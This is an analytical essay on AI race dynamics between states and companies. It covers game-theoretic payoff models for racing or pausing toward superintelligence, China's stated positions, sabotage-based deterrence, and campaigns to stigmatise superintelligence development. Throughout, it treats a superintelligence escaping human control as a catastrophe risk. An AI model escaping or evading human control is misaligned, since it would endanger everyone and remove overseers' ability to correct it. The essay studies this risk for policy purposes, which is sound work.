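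A government could respond by capping prices, taxing the extra profits, or making the companies license their existing models to competitors, as regulators have done with other essential technologies. Licensing would be the most direct remedy, but it would also put powerful models into more hands, and the inspectors might object to that.

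## Why would a state halt a race it hopes to win?

An American law can stop American companies but not Chinese ones, and the US government has its own reasons for wanting the lead. Governments can therefore make the same excuse as the companies, that if they stop alone, a rival may overtake them.

In response to the October 2025 statement, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to a plan for superintelligence from Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, backed by more than $53 billion. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quote the institute in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to answer its argument.

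The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two other versions of the objection that go further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for a safety treaty were "fanciful". He argued that a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that being months behind could mean being behind forever. Either side could break the treaty and gain a decisive lead, and each would expect the other to try. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is a bad model because a country can build nuclear weapons and never fire them, whereas on the campaigners' own account, building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. A country that kept its promise would therefore have no means of retaliating. Ash concluded that the logic of deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

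Even a government that believes the warnings may want to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), which opposes a race, gives an example in which the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If American leaders consider those two outcomes equally bad, they will build, because 10 per cent is less than 20. But the 20 per cent depends on what China does, and an agreement that brought it below 10 would make holding back the safer choice.

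### A game between two states

Roussel and colleagues set out to find when a moratorium would serve a state's own interests. (Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute.) In their model, two states each choose once, at the same time, whether to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk that the winner's superintelligence escapes control, and pausing carries none. The 15 per cent is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, whose typical estimate for outright extinction is about 5 per cent but who often give higher figures for very bad outcomes in general. Four other quantities matter:

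- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage over the other state. It is zero if they are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W. If W is 1, the winner takes everything.
- The cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states, whichever of them built it. If C is 4, the catastrophe is four times as bad as the prize is good.
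- The uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck matters. When σ is small, the more capable state almost always wins.

A state that races also moves faster, as if it had 0.15 more capability. Let s be a state's level of safety, which is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races. State *i*, playing against state *j*, can then expect

P(*i* wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(*i* loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C].

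The first half covers the cases in which state *i* wins. The state gets the prize if its AI is safe and suffers the catastrophe if not. The second half covers the cases in which the rival wins. State *i* then gets 1 − W if the rival's AI is safe and again suffers the catastrophe if not.

Suppose that the rivals are equal, W is 1, σ is 0.1 and C is 4. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−0.15/0.1)), or 82 per cent. Racing against a rival that pauses is therefore worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 4), or about 0.20. Pausing as well would be worth 0.50, an even chance of a prize worth 1. The same formula gives the other two payoffs:

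| Payoff to this state | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| It races | 0.20 | −0.18 |

Each state does best by copying the other, so this is a trust game. Both would much rather pause together than race together, but neither wants to pause alone. With these numbers, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 31 per cent likely to do the same.

The kind of game the states are in depends on the value of C. When C is below about 1.6, each state gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. When C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in the trust game, and the world is called Trust. Above about 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival races, and the world is called Safe Harmony.

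The fourth world, Subversion, occurs only when one state is ahead. Suppose one state leads by 0.2, more than the 0.15 a rival can gain by cutting corners. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the weaker state races because cutting corners is its best chance. So in this model the leading state has the most reason to pause, as the leading firm had in the earlier example of four companies.

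Changing W or σ moves the thresholds a good deal. For equal rivals, the formulas give:

| Stakes and uncertainty | Pausing pays if the rival pauses, once C exceeds | Pausing pays even if the rival races, once C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Pausing becomes easier when the loser keeps something, and when luck matters more, because speed then gives less of an advantage. Most people would consider human extinction far more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, which puts it well above the threshold. A government that accepted the 15 per cent figure should therefore be happy to pause alongside its rival if the catastrophe is extinction.

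Governments don't always value survival that way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treats defeat as worse than death. In the model, someone who considers defeat and catastrophe equally bad has a C of zero when W is 1, and will always race. Katzke and Futerman recount that the physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view. When he considered the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that risk.

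### A pause that still has a winner

When both states pause in this model, one of them still builds a superintelligence, but safely, so each can expect 0.50. A "pause" here is therefore a careful race. Under a prohibition nobody would get the prize, at least until scientists had solved the control problem, so the model supports pacing or a licence better than a ban.

A RAND model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) has the same limitation. It assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop artificial general intelligence, and that each chooses between a normal and an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra risk. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. Accelerating while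 the other country doesn't is worthwhile when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. For example, if A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 1.8, and in a trust game when it is above.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models a race in which a mutual halt is worth zero because nobody builds anything. A side that races alone either wins and gains G, or loses control, in which case everyone loses D. If the chance of losing control is p, racing alone is worth (1 − p)G − pD, which is worse than a mutual halt when D/G is greater than (1 − p)/p. For a halt to be better when p is 10 per cent, doom has to be more than nine times as bad as winning is good. When p is 1 per cent, it has to be more than 99 times as bad. Ash's threshold of 50 per cent holds only if doom is no worse than losing the race.

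At a 15 per cent risk, the figure is 5.7. The post measures gains and losses relative to a world without superintelligence, whereas Roussel and colleagues measure them (when W is 1) relative to the position of a state that has lost. On their scale, 5.7 becomes about 2.3, compared with their 1.6. A real halt is therefore only somewhat harder to justify than a careful race.

The models differ more on what happens when the rival won't stop. In the post's model, racing is always the better choice against a state that is racing, however bad doom would be, because the danger is the same whether one side races or both do. The same is true in RAND's. Roussel's model has a threshold of 8.9 only because a state that "pauses" is still building and has an 18 per cent chance of winning safely. The objection is right that, in the other two models, a state gains nothing by stopping completely while its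 rival carries on.

These models all assume that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. If the loser's AI could also escape, each extra racer would add to the danger, and stopping alone could be worthwhile. The second case is probably more realistic, because real companies carry on after a rival has beaten them.

Roussel's model also has a flaw that favours its conclusion, because it uses the same 15 per cent for both the danger of racing and the extra speed that racing provides. If the danger were 0.01 per cent, as Dean Ball suggested, racing would hardly make a state faster, and a joint pause would still be worthwhile once C exceeded about 4, whereas in the post's model doom would have to be 9,999 times as bad as winning is good. The post's answer is much more plausible, because a state that halts gives up all its speed however small the danger is.

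Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite the open letters of 2023, a YouGov poll that year in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, President Biden's order on AI safety, and the summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks. Nearly all of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and none of it measures how a government would weigh a catastrophe against defeat. American policy has since moved the other way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that staff cuts in early 2025 targeted most of the federal employees working on AI.

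### Does the winner take all?

The case for racing depends on W being close to 1. Its supporters usually say that superintelligence would give its first owner a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with the payoffs that a supporter would accept and change them in three steps:

| Payoff to one state | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
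|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supporter's view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are a prisoner's dilemma, and the last is a trust game. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters. The third row is a tie, so the conclusion depends on the final step, which assumes that states can cooperate well enough to gain something beyond avoiding a race. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the dangers only when both states race. A state racing alone could also lose control, and lowering its payoff to reflect that would produce a trust game without the final step.

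Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about a decisive advantage are more persuasive than the numbers. Capability may grow in small steps, so that a state at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would then need a long lead, and leads are hard to keep. Spies can steal a model, competitors can train their own models on its answers, and a frightened rival can sabotage the data centre. China's lag of about three months seems too short to give the United States a decisive advantage. Recursive self-improvement could turn three months into an enormous gap, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also make loss of control more likely, and a state that had lost control of its AI could not use it to dominate others.

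Katzke and Futerman accept that the winner would take all, and argue that this is a reason not to race. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, other nuclear powers would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished. An AI able to overpower another country's army would be just as dangerous to its owner if its owner lost control of it. Even if it obeyed, the few people controlling it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens. That would make a coup far easier, even in a country that had joined the race to protect democracy from a foreign dictator.

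The argument from war is the weakest of these, because it depends on the rival also believing in superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed country over seemingly harmless research. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They worry, too, that a race would make a war over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely.

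Aschenbrenner thinks a lead makes safety easier, since the leader could use part of it to take extra precautions and then negotiate from strength. Roussel's model supports his point about precautions. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would use its lead this way, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be safe. They also ask how the United States would make China accept its terms without a war.

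The papers that oppose a race are less independent than they look, because Dung is an author of three of them, including Roussel's, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is an author of two. RAND reached a similar result separately. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) found that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

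### What China says and does

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with a speech that treated AI as both an opportunity and a danger. He asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" (Xi, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He also called for AI to remain under human control at all times, and urged countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far or put one country's security above another's (Global Times, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*, 2026).

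The Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026) reported that Xi compared AI to a powerful horse that needs a rider, and wanted risk assessments, early warnings and emergency plans. He also promoted China's "AI Plus" policy, which aims to use AI in industry, farming, health care and schools. The country's AI industries were worth more than a trillion yuan in 2025 and were forecast to grow by over 30 per cent in 2026.

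When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun dismissed the idea, saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). Darth Sahara took this to mean that Beijing saw no reason for a pause (*Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, 2026). In November Xi again called for cooperation on AI, this time as a source of growth for the Asia-Pacific region (Gulf News, *Chinese President calls for stronger AI cooperation at APEC CEO Summit 2026*, 2026).

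Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to reach superintelligence first. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that the story of a Chinese race was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. If so, American efforts to get there first could push China into a race it had not joined.

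The evidence is weaker than that quotation suggests. Chinese companies publish powerful models that anyone can download, which a government would be unlikely to allow if it expected the winner to take everything. But giving models away is also a sensible way for a follower to win customers, so it is weak evidence of what China would do if it took the lead. Alibaba's plan also names superintelligence as its goal. And a government that doubts superintelligence would give the winner a decisive advantage may also doubt that it would cause a catastrophe. Guo's reply to Amodei suggests that China's C may be low. If its W is low too, China has little reason either to race to superintelligence or to sign a treaty against it.

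### Sabotage in place of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Meta's Alexandr Wang proposed a way to hold rivals back without trusting them, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Under it, no state would try to build a superintelligence, because it would expect others to wreck the project, first by secret sabotage, then by open cyberattack and, as a last resort, by striking its data centres.

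A fairly small threat of sabotage would be enough to deter racing in Roussel's model. With equal rivals, W at 1, σ at 0.1 and C at 1, a state whose rival pauses gets 0.57 from racing and 0.50 from pausing too. If the racer also faced an even chance of losing a fifth of the prize to sabotage, its expected loss of 0.10 would outweigh the gain of 0.07. The game would change from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust game without any country having to sign an agreement.

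Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see serious problems with deterrence. Bombing large data centres doesn't stop researchers from finding methods that eventually let a smaller cluster do the same work, so deterrence could slow progress but not halt it for good. Frontier projects will also get better at keeping intruders out. If secret sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a government might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed a forbidden training run was under way there. States would also want AI systems built to outmanoeuvre their rivals, and those might be the hardest kind to control.

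They don't reject deterrence, because a race could also lead to war and they can't tell which risk is greater. Deterrence might buy time to negotiate, but it could also make the countries too hostile to negotiate at all. It is hard to see how China could persuade Americans to let inspectors into their data centres while it was sabotaging them.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' military uses of AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This would suit a government that thinks a treaty is hopeless and sabotage too dangerous, but it would help much less against an AI that nobody controlled.

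### Stopping first

In the Roussel and RAND models, both sides choose at the same moment. Real governments can watch each other, so one can respond to the other's move. Suppose that both states have a C of 4 and the United States halts where China can see it. China can then expect a payoff of 0.50 by pausing and 0.20 by racing, so it pauses. If China's C is 1, it can expect 0.50 by pausing and 0.57 by racing, so it races. Whether stopping first is naive therefore depends on how much the rival fears a catastrophe, not on how much the country that stops fears one.

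This makes persuading the Chinese government at least as important as passing a law in the United States. Rendall and colleagues suggest starting with joint safety research and sharing the results, since no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such research could also raise a sceptical government's estimate of C if it showed that the danger was real.

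A government that distrusts its rival can promise to stop on condition that the rival stops too. Katzke and Futerman describe this as one way out of a trust game. The Sanders bill would instead stop American companies first and seek treaties afterwards. Delaying the ban until China had passed a matching one would largely answer the objection that China could keep going while America stopped, but it would also let either government block the halt by doing nothing.

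Each side would still have to check on the other. Katzke and Futerman think the checks needn't be perfect, because states that fear the race have little wish to cheat. In their example, pausing together is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and pausing alone 0. A state should pause if it believes there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. In the post's model, a state needs more confidence than that. If the risk of doom is 15 per cent, a state that considers doom 5.7 times as bad as winning is good should pause only if it is certain that its rival will. If it considers doom twice as bad as that, it needs to be only 50 per cent sure.

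Inspections also reveal secrets, and a state may prefer an arms race to showing its rival how its army works. Katzke and Futerman argued in December 2024 that this would be a small problem for superintelligence, because a project to build it would look different from ordinary AI work and wouldn't yet be part of the economy. By late 2026, however, the companies nearest to superintelligence were earning billions from the same models they were using to build better ones, so inspectors looking for a forbidden project would see a great deal of ordinary business and some military work too.

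Delay makes an agreement harder to keep, because the temptation to sprint grows as artificial general intelligence becomes more likely to arrive soon. Abraham and colleagues also study a version of their game with many rounds, in any of which it may arrive. While the countries wait, each earns ordinary returns from its AI industry, and if steady development pays better than a sprint, those returns help to hold an agreement together. The temptation to sprint for the final prize is weighted by the odds that it arrives in the current round. If each round is a year and the chance of arrival is 1 per cent, the odds are 1 to 99 and the temptation hardly matters. At 20 per cent it counts about 25 times as much, and at 50 per cent, 99 times.

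## What would it mean to stigmatise the pursuit of superintelligence?

In the two-state models, a government weighs the gains from winning against the losses from a catastrophe. Stigma would add a loss of standing, which a government that races would suffer even without a catastrophe. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that put the loss from catastrophe at only 1 gained 0.07 by racing against a rival that paused, so a loss of standing greater than 0.07 would be enough to make it pause. But both governments would have to face this loss, and Western campaigners have little influence over the reputations of Chinese officials.

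People who call for stigma disagree about whether it should fall on companies, engineers or senators.

### What a stigma is

The ancient Greeks cut or burnt signs into the bodies of slaves, criminals and traitors so that other people would avoid them, and called the signs stigma. The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Stigma* (1963), used the word for the disgrace itself, an attribute that is "deeply discrediting" and makes others see its bearer as tainted. He included physical deformities, blemishes of character such as dishonesty, and membership of a despised race, nation or religion. Stigmatising the pursuit of superintelligence would mean treating it as a blemish of character.

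Goffman stressed that no attribute is discrediting in itself. A middle-class boy thinks nothing of going to the library, but Goffman quotes a professional criminal who used to look over his shoulder before entering one, in case someone he knew saw him. Similarly, someone who works at a frontier AI company might impress people with the job at a party in San Francisco and be embarrassed by it at a family dinner elsewhere.

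Link and Phelan's *Conceptualizing Stigma* (2001) tightened the definition. In their account, people label a difference, attach a stereotype to the label, and set "them" apart from "us". The labelled people then lose status and suffer discrimination. Stigma requires all of this to happen together, and "it takes power to stigmatize". Their example is a group of psychiatric patients who call some of the staff "pill pushers", think them cold and arrogant, avoid them and joke about them. The staff are still not a stigmatised group, because the patients can't affect their jobs, homes or health care. For the same reason, Link and Phelan do not count lawyers, politicians or Wall Street investors as stigmatised, even if many people dislike them.

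On this definition, AI executives are in much the same position as the investors. Campaigners can easily supply a label and a stereotype, but they can't make a billionaire lose very much. They would need help from universities, banks, pension funds, governments and others that control things AI companies want. Link and Phelan treat stigma as a matter of degree, so partial success is possible.

Stigma differs from both milder and stronger kinds of disapproval. A critic can think an act badly wrong and still respect the person who does it, as Vance did when he told Amodei to stop building Frankenstein and added that everyone found him earnest. In a boycott, customers stop buying, often until a company meets some demand, and may have no opinion of its staff. Regulation works through legal penalties, and a company can pay a fine without anyone thinking less of it. A successful stigma may eventually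 become a taboo, a norm so strong that hardly anyone considers breaking it, whatever the gain. Tegmark's favourite example is human cloning. He told The World that it could have been enormously profitable, and implied that nobody does it.

### The goal, the companies, the staff, or AI in general

Tegmark says he wants to stigmatise a goal, the race to superintelligence, rather than a group of people. He likes self-driving cars and AI for medicine, and he sympathises with the chief executives. Leahy also spoke to the Canadian committee about stigmatising the work.

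But it is hard to discredit a goal without discrediting those who pursue it. In the same interview with The World, Tegmark complained of "unelected tech nerds in San Francisco who are drinking too much Red Bull". Key4biz's *Max Tegmark, chi è il fisico del MIT che vuole fermare l'AI* describes "Replacement AI", a satirical publicity stunt in San Francisco about companies replacing workers, which his campaign has also backed. One signatory of the October 2025 statement complained that the organisers' email said "Let's take our future back from Big Tech", which might put off sympathetic people who work there.

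A stigma also needs a label that ordinary people can apply. Debating Tegmark on the podcast Doom Debates, Dean Ball called the concept of superintelligence "quite nebulous". In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark (2025) replied to the many people who had asked why the statement didn't define its terms as carefully as a law would. He wrote that legislators agreed to ban child pornography before they worked out who counted as a child and what counted as pornography. The analogy shows that a movement can start without a legal definition. But everyone already had a clear idea of the worst cases of child pornography, whereas nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, so people may attach the stigma to the AI they do know, such as chatbots.

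Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, has gone much further than Tegmark. In a May 2023 essay, he predicted a moral backlash against AI research in general, in which the public would come to see working in AI as evil. He took no position then on whether this would be good. He has since called for immediately stigmatising everyone associated with building superintelligence. Two people who debated this with him online wanted a narrower target.

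| Who | What they would discredit | What they would spare |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | The race to superintelligence | AI tools that people can control |
| Miller in 2023 (a prediction) | AI researchers, companies, funders and suppliers | Almost nothing |
| Miller in later debates | Everyone associated with building superintelligence | Developers of narrow AI, such as self-driving cars |
| His first critic | People responsible for frontier development | Narrow AI, and people working to stop AI |
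| His second critic | At most, the heads of the companies | Ordinary researchers |

### Private objections and common knowledge

In Blaze Media's *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity* (2025), Tegmark told Glenn Beck that many people who oppose the race keep quiet because they feel powerless or expect others to call them Luddites. He said that less than 5 per cent of Americans want a race to superintelligence. If so, many silent objectors wrongly believe they are alone.

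Private disapproval only becomes stigma once people expect others to back them up. Suppose ten guests at a dinner privately disapprove of an eleventh, who trains frontier models. If each of the ten thinks the others admire him, they will all be polite and ask about his work, and his standing will not suffer. If one guest objects aloud and the others nod, each learns that the rest agree, and at the next dinner they can be cold to him without seeming odd. Game theorists would say that their disapproval has become common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows about it, everybody knows that everybody else knows, and so on.

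People can learn from an opinion poll that others object, but not whether those others would say so in company. Signing a public statement is stronger evidence because it risks some embarrassment. Nathan Labenz, who hosts Cognitive Revolution, said he had signed the 2025 statement partly to "help create common knowledge" that many well-informed people oppose a race. The mix of signatories also helps, since a conservative who sees Steve Bannon's name and a liberal who sees Susan Rice's both learn that the objection is respectable on their own side. In CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*, Tegmark said earlier arguments had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds".

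The problem is worse inside the companies. Tegmark wrote that someone at a leading company told him he would have signed but feared it would hurt his career. Tegmark invited such people to email him a promise to sign if a certain number of their colleagues did, suggesting five or ten.

This offer can produce many signatures at a company where nobody would sign first, though the number depends on who takes it up. Suppose that 40 people at a company would like to sign, but six would do it only if five colleagues did, 14 only if ten did, and 20 only if 30 did. Nobody will go first, so the company appears to contain no objectors. If all 40 send Tegmark their conditions, he can publish all their names at once, because each person would have 39 colleagues alongside. If ten of the most cautious never write to him, the other ten cautious ones will have only 29 colleagues with them and will drop out,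 which leaves 20 names.

An OpenAI employee who disagreed with the statement replied that colleagues were free to sign it and that he believed doing so would not harm them professionally. As far as he knew, nobody who had signed a petition for a California AI safety bill had faced any pushback. If he was right, people were staying quiet more because they feared punishment than because anyone had been punished.

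Miller thinks common knowledge is the main thing missing. His second critic cited a survey in which 55 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and 12 per cent disagreed, and was puzzled that the cause could seem to have the support of both a majority and a tiny minority. Miller answered that the majority needs to know it is a majority. The critic suspected that people defer to experts about unfamiliar dangers, as they once deferred to doctors about cigarettes. Many leading AI experts work for the companies, so a movement that shamed them could lose the people best able to convince the public.

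### Tegmark's route, through the legislature

Pieced together from his interviews and his post, Tegmark's theory has four steps:

1. Well-known people from many backgrounds publicly oppose the race, and others who agree discover that they are not alone.
2. Pursuing superintelligence becomes disreputable, so a politician who defends it loses support and one who attacks it risks little.
3. Legislators decide to ban it, and experts then settle the wording.
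4. The law binds every company, so no executive has to fear that a rival will carry on.

Under this theory, stigma is meant to create the political conditions for a law, even if it doesn't shame any company into stopping. Tegmark told The World that chief executives usually tell him in private that superintelligence is more or less inevitable, and so dangerous that only they can build it safely. He doesn't expect to shame them out of that belief, but the law he wants would apply to them whatever they believed.

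The weakest step is the second, because voters can disapprove of something without letting it decide their vote. If 95 per cent of voters opposed the race and one in 50 of those would change their vote over it, a politician who defended the race would lose just under 2 per cent of the vote. That would matter in a close contest but hardly at all in a safe seat, and campaign money from AI companies might win back some of those votes. Tegmark's poll measures how many people object but not how strongly, which a politician also needs to know.

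Some legislators have reached the third step without much help from the second. Common Dreams reported that after Meta's Alexander Wang announced in November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving, Congresswoman Ansari asked how many more of the industry's own engineers and scientists had to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated it. Sanders cited Hinton. Both appealed to fear and to the authority of experts, and neither needed to think AI researchers disreputable. Stigma might still influence politicians who accept the danger but want their own country to win anyway.

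Tegmark has also proposed the opposite order, in which the law comes first and creates the stigma. In an article carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2017), he called for an international treaty to stigmatise lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. Putting the law first fits Link and Phelan's point about power better, because a state, unlike a petition, can penalise the people it condemns. The two orders are compatible if law and stigma strengthen each other. A modest law, such as a duty to report large training runs, might make reckless companies look worse and so make a stricter law easier to pass, though the modest law would still have to be passed first.

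### Miller's route, without waiting for a law

Miller wrote his 2023 essay for a contest that asked how likely artificial general intelligence was by January 2043. He thought most forecasters had considered only how hard the technology was, and had ignored the possibility that the public would turn against the people building it. His chain runs as follows:

1. AI visibly harms people. Professionals such as lawyers and programmers lose their jobs, companies sell disturbing sexual products, and criminals use AI to kill.
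2. The public, which has grown up with Frankenstein and The Terminator, connects these harms to AI research and comes to see the work as evil.
3. Friends, partners and landlords avoid AI researchers, who move to respectable fields such as cybersecurity or computer games.
4. Investors drop AI companies, as many already avoid tobacco and weapons, and sell shares in any larger company that owns one.
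5. Law firms, banks and suppliers of computing stop serving the companies, and research slows to a crawl.

Laws may come later, but they aren't essential. Miller has said that stigma could work very quickly because nobody would have to wait for a regulation or a treaty. In his essay, though, he expected the backlash over lost jobs to come in roughly 5 to 20 years, while Leahy thinks superintelligence could arrive within two years.

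The fourth and fifth steps rely on what Goffman called courtesy stigma, in which disgrace spreads from a person to those connected with them, such as the spouse of a mental patient or the family of a hangman. He wrote that the effect weakens as it spreads. A friend of an AI researcher might feel it strongly, but a bank that handles payroll for the researcher's employer may hardly notice. A supplier of AI chips would also have to turn away some of its best customers.

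In the earlier example of four firms, a firm that stopped alone came out $30 billion worse off, so stigma would have to cost a firm more than that before it would stop by itself. If the job became so shameful that the firm had to double the pay of 2,000 researchers who each earn $1 million a year, it would spend an extra $10 billion over five years, a third of what is needed. Researchers would have to refuse to work there at any salary, or investors and customers would have to leave as well.

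The third step is the weakest. Goffman noted that some people fail to meet society's standards and are untroubled by it because their own beliefs protect them. One participant in the online debates told Miller something similar: AI developers mostly mix with other developers and with people who share their optimism about technology, so they may never learn that strangers despise them. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so a company could keep going with a small minority who didn't care about the stigma.

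Miller's own comparison is mixed evidence that stigma would work. He says that decades of hostility crushed the potential of fields such as behaviour genetics, the study of how genes affect behaviour, but that the researchers who stayed became thick-skinned and stubborn. He expects AI researchers to give way more easily because they are used to being admired. That may be true of many of them, but behaviour geneticists never had nine-figure job offers to make up for the hostility, as some AI researchers have.

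Other readers doubted the first two steps. One observed that the same reasoning about sex would have led people to expect bans on the internet and video games. Another pointed out that the most likely triggers come from narrow AI, which is not the main source of danger. People angry about lost jobs and sex robots might want rules on those and have no view on training runs.

The participant who doubted that ostracism would work suggested a boycott instead. Customers could change their search engine, browser or operating system, and the participant argued that the race would end overnight if the large technology companies lost their revenue. Miller thought it unrealistic to expect hundreds of millions of people to give up Gmail or Windows. He preferred pressure from people who know an AI developer, since one friend's disapproval counts for more than one cancelled account. Each may be right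 to doubt the other's plan. Giving up Gmail is a nuisance, and Google would barely notice the loss of one customer. Miller's plan is limited because most people have never met an AI developer.

Miller also argues, more convincingly, that stigma would help enforce a ban. Police and soldiers are more willing to act against people they think are doing wrong, and neighbours and co-workers would report secret projects, as they report human traffickers. Scher and colleagues expected inspectors to have great difficulty finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips, but a disapproving co-worker could find one much more easily than a satellite could.

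### Is it fair to shame an engineer?

Miller argues for shaming individual AI developers on the grounds that they are making fortunes by endangering everyone else without their consent. The public can take away their prestige more easily than their salaries. He rules out violence and says developers have plenty of other well-paid careers to choose from.

Miller's first critic accepted most of this but objected to the phrase "associated with". The critic wanted heavy social consequences for people responsible for building superintelligence, and pointed out that people who make self-driving cars are also associated with AI, as in a sense are those trying to stop it, who spend their time on the same subject. Miller largely agreed, and wished there were better words to distinguish safe, narrow AI from attempts to build a "Sand God". This was a bigger concession than either of them acknowledged,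 because in the 2023 essay companies run short of money and services when disgrace spreads to investors, bankers and caterers, who are only associated with the work. A stigma limited to the people responsible would be fairer, but it would lose much of its power to slow research directly.

Doing only a small share of the work is a poor excuse for an engineer to stay at a company racing to build superintelligence. In the four-firm example, one firm's exit cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which saves 80 million lives on average. If the firm's 2,000 researchers were equally important, each would account for 40,000 of those lives. Even on Dean Ball's estimate of the danger, which is a thousandth as large, each would account for 40. A better excuse is that the company would hire a replacement, in which case leaving would save far fewer lives. That excuse weakens if many people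 leave together or if good replacements are scarce.

The strongest defence against this stigma is that people honestly disagree. Tegmark's post divided people concerned about AI safety into Camp A, who want a responsible company to reach superintelligence first, and Camp B, who don't want anyone to race. A supporter of Camp B replied that "sometimes you have to shame people", but did not think members of Camp A immoral just for holding their view. Another reader was harsher and compared Camp A to the statisticians who denied that smoking caused cancer. A reader on Camp A's side was annoyed by the exercise. He said he supported global coordination but thought a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop alone.

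The comparison with smoking is currently unfair. Those statisticians were disputing large studies of people who had smoked, whereas estimates of the danger from superintelligence differ by a factor of a thousand and nobody has the data to settle them. A researcher who sincerely puts the risk at 0.01 per cent may be mistaken without being immoral. Someone who puts it above 10 per cent and carries on is more to blame, and usually argues that a less careful person would otherwise do the job.

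That answer can excuse building, but it can't excuse opposing a law that would stop every company at once. A chief executive can support such a law without falling behind competitors, because they would have to stop too. If he believes the danger is large and says that competition leaves him no choice, but then lobbies against binding rules, he no longer has that excuse. Shaming him for the lobbying would be much fairer than shaming a programmer for doing their job, and it would also suit Tegmark's theory, which depends on the law.

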